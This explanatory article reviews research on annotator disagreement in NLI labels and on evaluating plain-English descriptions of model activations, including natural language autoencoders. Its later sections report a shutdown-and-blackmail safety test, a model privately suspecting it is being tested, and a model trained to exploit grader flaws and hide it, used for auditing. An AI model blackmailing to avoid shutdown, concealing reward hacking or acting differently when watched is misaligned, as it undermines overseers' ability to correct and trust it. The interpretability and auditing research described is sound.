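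After 100 new annotators labeled each item, the majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. The extra labels corrected one item in which the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. The extra labels did not resolve another item, in which the premise describes someone gliding with a huge parachute and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety. The new annotators split 50 to 50 between entailment and neutral.

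These rates apply only to items that already had low agreement. The changed labels make up about 4% of the full SNLI set and 5% of the full MNLI set that the items came from.

### Why people choose different labels

Jiang and de Marneffe examined 450 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI and sorted the likely sources of disagreement into ten categories. An item can belong to more than one category.

| Class | Source of disagreement | Example | Items |
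| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain meaning | Likely but uncertain inference | Does Sir James agree with a remark if he nods? | 165 |
| Uncertain meaning | Word meaning | Is 40,000 "many people" for a stadium? | 124 |
| Uncertain meaning | Implicature | Does "some of the most authentic" mean "not all"? | 24 |
| Uncertain meaning | Typos and fragments | "profit rather" | 22 |
| Uncertain meaning | Presupposition | Does "What changed?" contradict "Nothing changed"? | 12 |
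| Unclear task | Coreference | Do both sentences mean the same prime minister? | 75 |
| Unclear task | Questions as hypotheses | Does "Where is art?" entail another question? | 15 |
| Unclear task | Time | Does a rule apply before or after a product's release? | 12 |
| Annotator habits | Accepting small additions | The hypothesis adds "said the report" | 51 |
| Annotator habits | Relying on shared words | The two sentences share most of their nouns | 8 |

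Disagreement over a single example can have several sources. One premise states that a park opened in 1935 and received Corbett's name after India became independent. The hypothesis is "The park used to be named after Corbett." This is true if "used to" only means that the park had the name at some point, but the phrase also suggests that the park no longer has it. The answer also depends on what date the reader has in mind. The annotators split 36, 34 and 30 among entailment, neutral and contradiction.

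Even a label with high agreement may not be strictly correct. In the item that adds "said the report", 97 of 100 annotators chose entailment, although the premise doesn't mention a report. A probe that matched their labels would have learned how people read the sentence rather than what the premise logically entails.

Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that the same split in labels can arise in two ways. After reading that Sir James nodded at "It's absurd", 63 annotators chose entailment for "Sir James thinks it's absurd" and 35 chose neutral. Perhaps they all thought he probably agreed, and differed only in how sure they needed to be to choose entailment. In the product release example, the answer depends on which time a reader has in mind. Readers who think of the time after the release can be certain of entailment, while those who think of the time before it are unsure whether to choose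 neutral or contradiction. The label counts don't distinguish these cases, so a probe that reproduces them could be tracking either how likely the statement is or a mixture of readings. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest letting people choose several labels, give a rating on a sliding scale, or explain their answers.

Some labels are mistakes. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, tried to identify these by having annotators check their own work. Four annotators labelled 500 of the MNLI items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, giving 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without seeing who had written it. A label counted as an error if every annotator who had chosen it rejected their own explanation for it.

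| Labels kept | Average labels per item | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Those an author still accepted | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Those that most of the other annotators accepted | 1.28 | 0.69 |

About 15% of the labels were errors by this test, but many items still had more than one valid label. The rise in agreement is partly automatic, especially in the last row, because removing labels that other annotators reject leaves fewer to disagree about.

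The two checks, an annotator's own review and review by other annotators, can also conflict. In one example, the premise states that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each preprinted insert, and the hypothesis is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction and later rejected that answer, but two of the other three accepted it. Whether the label is an error or a valid reading depends on whether the original annotator's judgment or the others' takes priority.

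*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) expresses the distinction between error and interpretation statistically. Annotator i has an intended reading of item j (μ_ij), and a momentary error on occasion t (ε_ijt) can make the actual label differ from it. This suggests asking the same people twice. A change in one person's answer points to error, while stable differences between people point to interpretation. Weber-Genzel and colleagues' second round comes close to this, but reading other people's explanations may have changed annotators' minds.

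### Can formal semantics predict the disagreement?

Exact rules exist for words like "not", "every" and "most", so it would be useful if these words explained where people disagree. Choi (2026) used *monotonicity* to test this on ChaosNLI in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* "Some dogs bark" stays true if "animals" replaces "dogs", so the position of "dogs" is upward monotone. "No dogs bark" doesn't entail "No animals bark", so a reader who just checks whether the hypothesis uses a more general word than the premise can go wrong.

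A program marked 555 of the 3,113 hypotheses as containing a word such as "no", "most" or "only" that disrupts the upward pattern. Choi measured disagreement by the entropy of the 100 labels, which is zero when everyone agrees. A random marked hypothesis has higher entropy than a random unmarked one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if the words made no difference. Some of this difference comes from pooling two datasets, since MNLI has both more disagreement and more of these words. Within MNLI, the figure for words like "no" and "few" is only about 55%.

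The program also made mistakes, such as treating "little" in "little children" as a negative word. Choi hand-checked 300 hypotheses and estimated that about 11% of the marked ones shouldn't have been marked. If the errors were distributed in the worst possible way, the group difference could shrink to a negligible size.

For single items, the monotonicity classes explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in entropy. A classifier with 20 formal features distinguished items with above-median disagreement from the rest with an AUC of 0.606, where 0.5 is chance. Choi also found no detectable difference in the share of errors or the kinds of explanation that annotators gave. The items all came from a low-agreement sample, so the words might matter more in ordinary data. But in this sample, the part of language with exact rules helps little in predicting which items need more than one label.

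### Scoring a probe against a split

Suppose that 55% of annotators choose entailment for an item, 40% choose neutral and 5% choose contradiction. A probe reads a model's activations and gives the three labels probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%. It picks the majority label, so by the usual standard it is right. But its KL divergence from the human distribution is

D(p ‖ q) = 0.55 ln(0.55/0.95) + 0.40 ln(0.40/0.04) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.01) ≈ 0.70

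in *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. Most of this comes from the second term, because the probe gives a tenth of the human share to neutral. Other outputs would score quite differently on the same item.

| Probe's output | Picks the majority label? | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95 / 4 / 1 | Yes | 0.70 |
| 33 / 33 / 33 | No preference | 0.25 |
| 45 / 50 / 5 | No | 0.02 |
| 60 / 35 / 5 | Yes | 0.006 |

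The third probe predicts the wrong majority answer, but it matches the split among readers far better than the first. The second also matches the split better than the first, even though it gives every answer the same probability. Researchers should therefore compare a probe with fixed guesses, such as equal probabilities or the average split over the training items.

A probe's overconfidence may come from its training. If the training data contain only majority labels, the probe can reduce its loss by moving towards certainty, even for an item with a 55 to 40 split. Researchers can instead train it on the full distribution p, using the loss

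−Σ_i p_i ln q_i = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

Since H(p) doesn't depend on the probe, the loss is lowest when q equals p. Yung, Ignatev and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of training in *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition*, using a task where people choose a connective, such as "because", to join two sentences. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa rather than training a probe. With 17 possible relations, training on distributions brought the model's predictions closer to the distribution of human labels and raised its accuracy on the majority label from 44% to 47%.

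A probe trained this way still needs the usual controls, because it might predict the human split from the words alone.

### Five people are too few

The 55/40/5 split was an assumption, and researchers have to estimate the real split from a sample of annotators. The estimated share for entailment has a standard error of about 22 percentage points with five annotators and 5 points with a hundred. There is a 77% chance that none of the five chooses contradiction, and a 32% chance that at least three choose neutral, reversing the majority. With a hundred annotators, the chance of a reversal is about 5%.

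Even a probe with exactly the right output, 55/40/5, would have an average KL divergence of 0.20 from the labels of five people, but only about 0.01 from those of a hundred. With only five labels per item, a researcher would have trouble distinguishing a perfect probe from a mediocre one on any single item, although averaging over many items helps.

Nie and colleagues had a second group of 100 label 200 random items from each dataset to measure how well people predict other people's labels. The table compares that group with guessing every label equally and with the best result from nine older models such as BERT. The best model differs between rows.

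| | SNLI items | MNLI items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence: equal guessing | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| KL divergence: best model | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| KL divergence: second human group | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Agreement with the new majority: best model | 79% | 64% |
| Agreement with the new majority: second human group | 94% | 86% |

On these MNLI items, assigning equal probability to every label came closer to the human distribution than any of the models did. The majority labels from two groups of a hundred people differed on 14% of the items, so a probe shouldn't be expected to reach 100% accuracy.

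A probe that captured the population's views could score better than the second group's KL divergence of 0.04, because two groups of 100 from the same population, choosing among three labels, would differ by about 0.02 through sampling alone. The 0.04 figure applies only to workers recruited and screened in the same way, and lawyers, for example, might read a sentence about a product's release differently.

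### Do language models reproduce the split?

Newer models have come closer to the human distributions. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) compared six Llama and Mistral models with the ChaosNLI labels. Unlike Nie and colleagues, they found that larger models were closer to people. The gap shrank steadily during training but remained much larger than the gap between two human groups. They also examined 40 supposed errors on MNLI by the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, and found some ambiguity or room for interpretation in all of them.

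These comparisons use the probabilities a model gives to each answer. Researchers can also ask the model what share of people would choose each label. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) reports that the model's answers to this question vary little and often follow stock splits such as 90% to 10%.

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning helps models predict how people disagree when labelling hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They compared ordinary chat models with DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models, which had extra training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The models had 8 to 671 billion parameters. In one test, they used only texts on which a third to a half of annotators had chosen the minority label. The table gives the average gap between the predicted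 and actual share of people choosing a label, calculated from the paper's results for five sets of labels.

| Model | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat model answering directly | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Chat model reasoning step by step | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Reasoning model | 0.25 | 0.26 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that the way the reasoning models were trained harms their predictions when people strongly disagree. The averages support a narrower conclusion, because without examples, the reasoning models did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step but slightly better than chat models that answered directly.

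None of these results is good, because the researchers chose texts for which the actual share always lies between a third and two-thirds. A probe could pass this test by answering 50% every time, which would give an average gap of at most 0.17. On randomly chosen texts, where that strategy fails, the correlation between the predicted and actual amounts of disagreement averaged between 0.06 and 0.42, depending on the dataset and method.

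Ni and colleagues also examined the models' reasoning on a sample of 40 texts. In 85% of cases, the reasoning models' responses focused on the annotation guidelines and assumed that everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat models' responses considered people's different backgrounds. This fits the idea that training on problems with one right answer leads a model to treat other problems as if they had one too, though the sample is small.

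In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four small models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, label 2,000 Reddit comments using 28 emotion labels. They sampled 40 answers per comment from each model and measured whether the answers varied more when people disagreed more. The correlation between the entropy of the human labels and that of the model answers was only 0.20 to 0.24. A RoBERTa model trained on labels from the same dataset reached 0.47.

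The human entropy in that comparison is noisy because each comment had only three to five annotators. This noise lowers the correlation for every model, so the figures probably understate how well the models track disagreement. RoBERTa was compared with the same noisy data and did twice as well, so noise can't fully explain the chat models' lower correlations. The chat models did best on emotions with obvious vocabulary, such as gratitude, and worst on ones that depend on context, such as realisation. They may have relied on words like "thanks" in cases where people considered what the writer meant.

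### Being unsure and knowing that readers differ

A model can be uncertain about an answer without representing any disagreement between readers. A model trained on little Welsh might give entailment 60% and neutral 40% for a Welsh sentence that every Welsh speaker reads the same way. Another model could give the same probabilities for an English sentence because it represents, with no uncertainty, that English speakers split 60 to 40 over whether 40,000 is "many people".

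Ni and colleagues make a related point about *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If 60% of people choose one label, a model that predicts that label with complete confidence is right and has no calibration error, but its answer leaves out what the other 40% think. Inoshita and colleagues caution that sampling a model's answers repeatedly isn't the same as asking different people.

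*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 models disagreed with each other substantially more on texts on which human coders also disagreed. This suggests that the same texts are difficult for both models and people. But each model could give a single confident answer without representing that another reader might choose differently.

Studying activations could help separate these possibilities, but almost all the evidence so far concerns outputs. Few studies test whether a model's hidden states encode how people's labels divide. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, describes many systems that predict label distributions or individual annotators' choices. These systems learn from human labels, so their success doesn't show that an ordinary language model already represents the disagreement.

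*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) does examine activations. It trains a linear regression at each layer to predict human uncertainty about multiple-choice questions from the activation at the last token. It measures uncertainty by the entropy of people's answers and by how long they took to respond. But these questions have correct answers, so high entropy may just mean that many people didn't know them. Entropy also doesn't show which answers people chose. A 55/40/5 split has the same entropy as a 5/40/55 split, even though the most common answer in one is the least common in the other.

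A more direct test would use items on which the model is equally confident but people differ in how much they agree. If a probe trained on the full distributions of people's answers still predicted the human split, it couldn't be relying on the model's own uncertainty. Researchers could then add difficult items that experts all answer the same way. A probe that detects disagreement should predict little of it on these items, while one that detects difficulty would predict a lot. Researchers would also need patching to find out whether the model uses the information, for example when someone asks whether other readers might object to its interpretation.

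### Which disagreements are worth matching

A probe that matches the raw labels perfectly will also match the annotators' mistakes. In ChaosNLI, even screened workers gave the wrong answer to about 8% of the nearly unanimous items. In the invented 55/40/5 example, mistakes could therefore account for all of the 5% who chose contradiction, but they are much less likely to explain the 40% who chose neutral. A score that rewards a probe for matching the last few percentage points may be rewarding it for reproducing careless mistakes.

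Yung and colleagues give a stronger reason for caution. They examined 300 labels, three for each of 100 sentence pairs, and judged why the annotators disagreed.

| Category | Share of labels |
| --- | --- |
| Agreed with at least one other annotator | 35% |
| Differed because the text was ambiguous | 31% |
| Differed because the text was hard to process | 15% |
| Differed through error | 11% |
| Differed because of the task's design | 8% |

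Only about half of the differing labels came from real ambiguity. The researchers sorted the labels themselves and acknowledge that ambiguity and error are hard to tell apart in this task, so the exact shares are uncertain. Some annotators also chose "no direct relation" when a pair of sentences was difficult, even though a relation existed. A model trained to predict individual annotators' choices did badly on these cases, perhaps because the annotators had given up rather than applied a consistent reading.

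The right response depends on the source of the disagreement. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three sources of disagreement over whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Some annotators misunderstand the task and rate the whole exchange instead of only the reply, which calls for better training. Others find the rules unclear, for example on whether a ban on offensive language covers quoting it in a lesson, which calls for clearer rules. Still others understand the rules but hold different values, and neither training nor rewriting the rules will remove that disagreement. The researchers add that the last two sources can be hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means choosing between values.

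Researchers can choose the standard to suit the claim they are testing, rather than discard every minority view as error, which would bring back the problems of the majority label. To test whether a model represents the possible readings of a sentence, they could use only the labels that annotators still defend after seeing other people's explanations, and ignore the exact percentage of annotators who chose each label. They need the full distribution of answers from a large sample of a particular group, including its mistakes, to test whether the model represents how that group would answer.

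## How can a description of an activation in plain English be tested?

A probe assigns labels that researchers fixed in advance, such as "entailment" and "neutral". Many other findings about language models are stated in ordinary English, such as "this feature responds to apologies", with no formal specification. A reader has to decide whether "I regret to inform you" or a sarcastic "so sorry to bother you" counts as an apology. Two researchers who decide differently could look at the same activations and disagree about whether the description is correct.

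A description such as "apology" could mean that the feature is active when the text contains an apology, or that the feature makes the model apologise. Researchers can test the first reading by running text through the model, but to test the second they have to change the feature and watch the output.

### Scoring a label by its predictions

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI handled the first problem by leaving the interpretation of the label to a language model. They worked on individual neurons in GPT-2. One model reads passages that strongly activate a neuron and writes a label for it. Another model sees only the label and a piece of text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, write as

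s = (1/n) Σ_i (a_i − μ_a)(c_i − μ_c) / (σ_a σ_c)

Here a_i is the actual activation at token i, c_i is the predicted one, and μ and σ are the means and standard deviations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the label is no help. The score depends on how the predicting model interprets the label. Using a model this way makes the test easy to repeat, but a good label can get a low score if the model misinterprets it.

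A wrong label can also get a high score. Suppose a feature is active exactly when a passage contains the word "loan", and someone labels it "banking". In 1,000 business articles, 100 contain "loan", 120 are about banking, and 90 fit both, so the correlation is 0.80. In 1,000 articles of sports and local news, where footballers go out on loan and libraries lend books, 100 contain "loan", 50 are about banking, and only 20 fit both, so the correlation drops to 0.23. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) notes that Bills and colleagues recognised this weakness in their score, which can be high whether a label captures what a neuron does or only something correlated with it.

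In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at the sentences that most activated a given neuron in BERT. Within one collection of text, these sentences often shared an obvious pattern, so the neuron seemed to encode a simple concept. In another collection, the top sentences for the same neuron shared a different pattern. The same thing happened with directions that combine many neurons. They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the data, since any one collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Fresh sentences from the same collection won't expose this problem, so a researcher needs to test the description on text from another collection.

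### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

The choice of score matters as well as the choice of text. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets. It is active on photographs of two dogs and a cat, but not on photographs of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of activating photographs that fit the label, and precision is the share of photographs fitting the label that activate the neuron. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the two groups.

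| Label | Recall | Precision | Jaccard index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

One of the most common ways to check a label is to show people the inputs that most activate a neuron and ask whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, the share of activating inputs that the label fits. If a neuron responds to pets, the label "animal" would therefore score as well as "pet". Precision, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron, would be lower for "animal", but it would be as high for "dog" as for "pet".

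Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests for any scoring method. The *missing labels test* makes a correct label too narrow by randomly deleting half of the cases it covers, and the *extra labels test* makes it too broad by adding cases. A sound score should fall in both tests. Only five of the 18 scores they examined passed, including Pearson correlation, the F1 score and the Jaccard index.

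Bills and colleagues used Pearson correlation, but on a sample that combined a neuron's strongest activations with random text. Correlation no longer passes with that sampling, probably because a label's mistakes are too rare to appear in the sample. If a neuron is active on one passage in 10,000, and its label covers those passages and an equal number of others, a random sample of 50 passages has about a 0.5% chance of including one that the label wrongly covers.

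Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as necessary but not sufficient. In the six photographs, "pets" and "dogs and cats" apply to the same three, so every score rates the two labels equally. A photograph of a hamster would separate them, but someone has to think of including it. The scores also measure only which inputs activate a neuron, not whether the neuron affects what the model does.

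### How a natural language autoencoder works

A neuron's label has to fit every text in which the neuron is active. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead describe one whole activation at a time, in a few short paragraphs. They work mainly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model being studied. The *verbaliser* turns an activation into text, and the *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. Comparing the reconstruction with the original activation requires no labels, and if the two are close, the text must have carried much of the information in the original.

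The verbaliser reads a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, and the activation is inserted where a word's starting vector would go. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned formula converts its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

Unmodified copies of the model produce nonsense when given this job, because the verbaliser has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. The researchers cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of the text a language model would be using there to predict what comes next. They train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. Claude writes the summaries from the text alone,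 and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

After the warm start, each training step works like this:

1. The verbaliser writes several descriptions z of an activation h.
2. The reconstructor produces an activation ĥ(z) from each description.
3. Each description earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ(z)‖², which is highest when the reconstruction is closest.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions like the best ones, and ordinary regression moves the reconstructor's outputs closer to h.

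This reward doesn't require readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore also penalise the verbaliser for drifting away from the way it wrote after the warm start. In simplified form, it maximises the average of

−‖h − ĥ(z)‖² − β D(V ‖ V₀)

where V is the verbaliser's current probability distribution over text, V₀ is its distribution after the warm start, D is the KL divergence and β sets the strength of the penalty.

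The standard measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

E is the average over many activations, and h̄ is the mean activation. Guessing h̄ every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared error is 0.80 for guessing the mean and 0.24 for the NLA, the FVE is 0.70. The warm start alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raises it to 0.6 to 0.8.

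The two halves train together, so they could develop a private code in which "rabbit" stands for something unrelated to rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the reconstructor relies mostly on the text's ordinary meaning.

### Removing claims and editing them

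The descriptions contain many false details. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's public announcement of the method, includes a description that attributes the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a prompt containing nothing like them. Researchers call these invented details *confabulations*.

If accurate descriptions produce better reconstructions, true claims should help the reconstructor more than false ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by deleting one claim at a time from descriptions of ordinary text and measuring how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones. Among the false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both patterns held on average but were noisy, so the change in error is a poor guide to whether any single claim is true.

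Other signs were more useful. Claims about a text's general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations, and claims that also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description got the theme right but the name wrong, naming a Korean historical chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

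Deleting claims shows what the reconstructor needs, but not whether the model itself uses the information. To test that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description and used the result to steer the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier research found that another Claude model chooses the rhyme before starting the second line. The description of Opus's activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times.

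The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and took the difference Δ between the two outputs. They then added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. When α was at least 0.5, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

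This edit put the word "mouse" into the description, so the vector may have made that word more likely whatever the model had been planning. A second experiment avoided this problem because its edit didn't name the answer it produced. A system prompt gave Opus a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always replied with an even one. The researchers changed references to reward in the description into references to penalty, and steered with the difference. Odd answers became more common, and the increase was larger than with a random vector. However, Opus's original tendency to give even numbers changes with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

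### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that the text identifies the activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. In one of their invented examples, a description lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model has decided to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to find the right vector. If someone replaces the rest with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score changes only as much as the new words change the reconstruction. A false description therefore scores as well as a true one if it leads to the same vector.

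They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers swapped it for a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the Texas feature had played no part in the answer, the swap would have changed nothing. Reconstruction does not test whether what a description mentions played a part in the answer. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first explains how the model reached Texas. If a reconstructor needed only the identity of the state, the two descriptions would score equally.

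The claim-removal results fit this objection. A false claim about the right subject helps reconstruction more than a false claim about the wrong subject, as expected if reconstruction depends on how close a claim is to the subject rather than whether it is true. The experiment also tested only claims about the input text. It did not test claims about what the model was doing with the text, which are the kind that Šekrst and Geld doubt.

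They overstate their case by calling the score "completely insensitive" to the describing part of the text. Elsewhere they accept that describing words can change the reconstruction, and that the score rewards those words when they do. Suppose a model's activations when it plans to write "rabbit" differ from those when it has just read the word. Then "plans to rhyme with *rabbit*" should reconstruct a planning activation better than "has just read the word *rabbit*", and training will favour the true description. The score can't distinguish a true description from a false one when both lead to the same vector.

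Šekrst and Geld suggest a test that works in both situations. A researcher edits only the describing clause and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the output barely changes, the score gives no support for the clause. If it changes, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two outputs and check whether its behaviour changes as expected from the clause. For an activation at "bank", one could replace "the writer means a riverside" with "the writer means a lender" and check whether the continuation moves from water to money. Paraphrases of the original clause should have little effect, so they would make a good control.

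### How far outside evidence reaches

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use NLAs to generate hypotheses and then look for other evidence, rather than treating reconstruction as proof. That evidence is sometimes strong. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. On a prompt that mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word appeared, and long before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. They later found such examples in the training data. The search could easily have turned up nothing, so it was a real test of the hypothesis, though finding the examples doesn't confirm every detail of the descriptions.

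Hidden beliefs are much harder to check, because nobody can look up what the model believed. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and the testers watch whether it blackmails the engineer. In one run, the model didn't attempt blackmail or write that it suspected a test, but a description of one of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

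Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that ought to affect whether the model believes it is being tested. The descriptions showed signs of suspicion more often during tests than in ordinary use. These signs became rarer, or at least no more common, when the researchers rewrote test prompts to look realistic. They became more common when the researchers steered the model towards the idea that it was being tested, and less common when they steered it away.

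Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows only that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. That state might encode that the prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. The rewriting experiment can't rule this out, because rewriting changes the format too. In one example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a chatty message from someone in a laboratory.

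The steering experiment is better evidence against the format explanation, since the vector came from comparing a prompt saying that the model was in a test with a matched prompt that didn't say so. But a verbaliser that can read the added vector will mention tests whether or not the model believes it is in one. A change in some other behaviour that depends on this belief, as the answer "Sacramento" depended on California, would be more convincing.

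Another approach is to test whether the descriptions help investigators uncover something deliberately trained into a model. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that grades its replies, and to hide that it was doing so. Automated investigators then tried to find out why the model behaved oddly, such as why it put chocolate in recipes. Without access to the training data, investigators with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those using other tools.

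The success rate is low, but because the motive was planted, the descriptions can be checked against a known answer. It is less certain that a correct description got that answer from the activations. The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so it had the same training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such descriptions can reflect the verbaliser's own knowledge. A useful control would be to give the verbaliser activations from a version of Haiku without the hidden motive. If it still wrote about flaws in the grading system, the information must have come from the verbaliser.

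### Better reconstruction, more invention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. One might have expected it to fall as reconstruction improved, since true claims help the reconstructor more than false ones. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the rate rose.

One language model served as a judge in three roles. First, it saw only the description and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense. Second, it compared each claim in the description with the source. Third, it counted writing defects, such as contradictions and unfinished sentences. As training went on, the descriptions became more useful for answering questions but also contained more unsupported claims and writing defects. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects had correlations of 0.78,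 0.96 and 0.90 with reconstruction quality in the three models.

One of their examples suggests how a false claim can be useful. The source gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description has "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell" instead. All three are wrong, but each surname contains "ell", as "Grizzell" does. The reconstructor may have used this approximate spelling to help identify the activation, even though the names misinform the reader.

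Lek and colleagues also found a gap in what the reward can recognise. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and a description correctly narrows it down to the first two. The reconstructor must still output a single vector. If activations and reconstructions all have length 1, its lowest possible average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. The average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is zero, as is the average of all four, so the lowest error is 2 with or without the description. The verbaliser gets no reward for ruling out half of the possibilities.

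Their alternative, *Flow-NLA*, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same description is now enough to identify which of the two was the original activation. The table compares Flow-NLA with conventionally trained NLAs, some released by Anthropic and others trained by Lek and colleagues.

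| Model and NLA | Claims without support in the source | Writing defects per description | Correct answers about the source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 92.6% | 2.45 | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 83.7% | 1.63 | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Flow-NLA | 71.9% | 0.99 | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B, released | 83.1% | 1.78 | 84.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B, retrained | 77.8% | 1.38 | 84.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA | 60.8% | 0.89 | 83.8% |
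| Apertus-v1.5-8B, retrained | 81.3% | 1.50 | 77.5% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, Flow-NLA | 72.8% | 0.75 | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA produced fewer unsupported claims in all three models while remaining about as useful for answering questions, but most of its claims still lacked support. The first column includes claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts, so the share that are definitely false is smaller. The new reward doesn't check claims against the source either. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the set-ups may account for some of the improvement.

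### What longer training improves and what it harms

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) added a direct reward for true claims when training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on the model Qwen3-8B, with Claude Opus 4.8 judging the claims. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, mainly because they became vague. For example, one source passage was about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, while the NLA trained with the extra reward mentioned only a "likely university setting".

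Using the reward only for a short final phase worked better. Accuracy rose substantially, and a vagueness score increased only from 3.2 to 3.6. But the judge was told not to credit or penalise claims about the model's inner state, because it couldn't check them. The extra reward therefore doesn't directly train the verbaliser to describe the model's processing more accurately.

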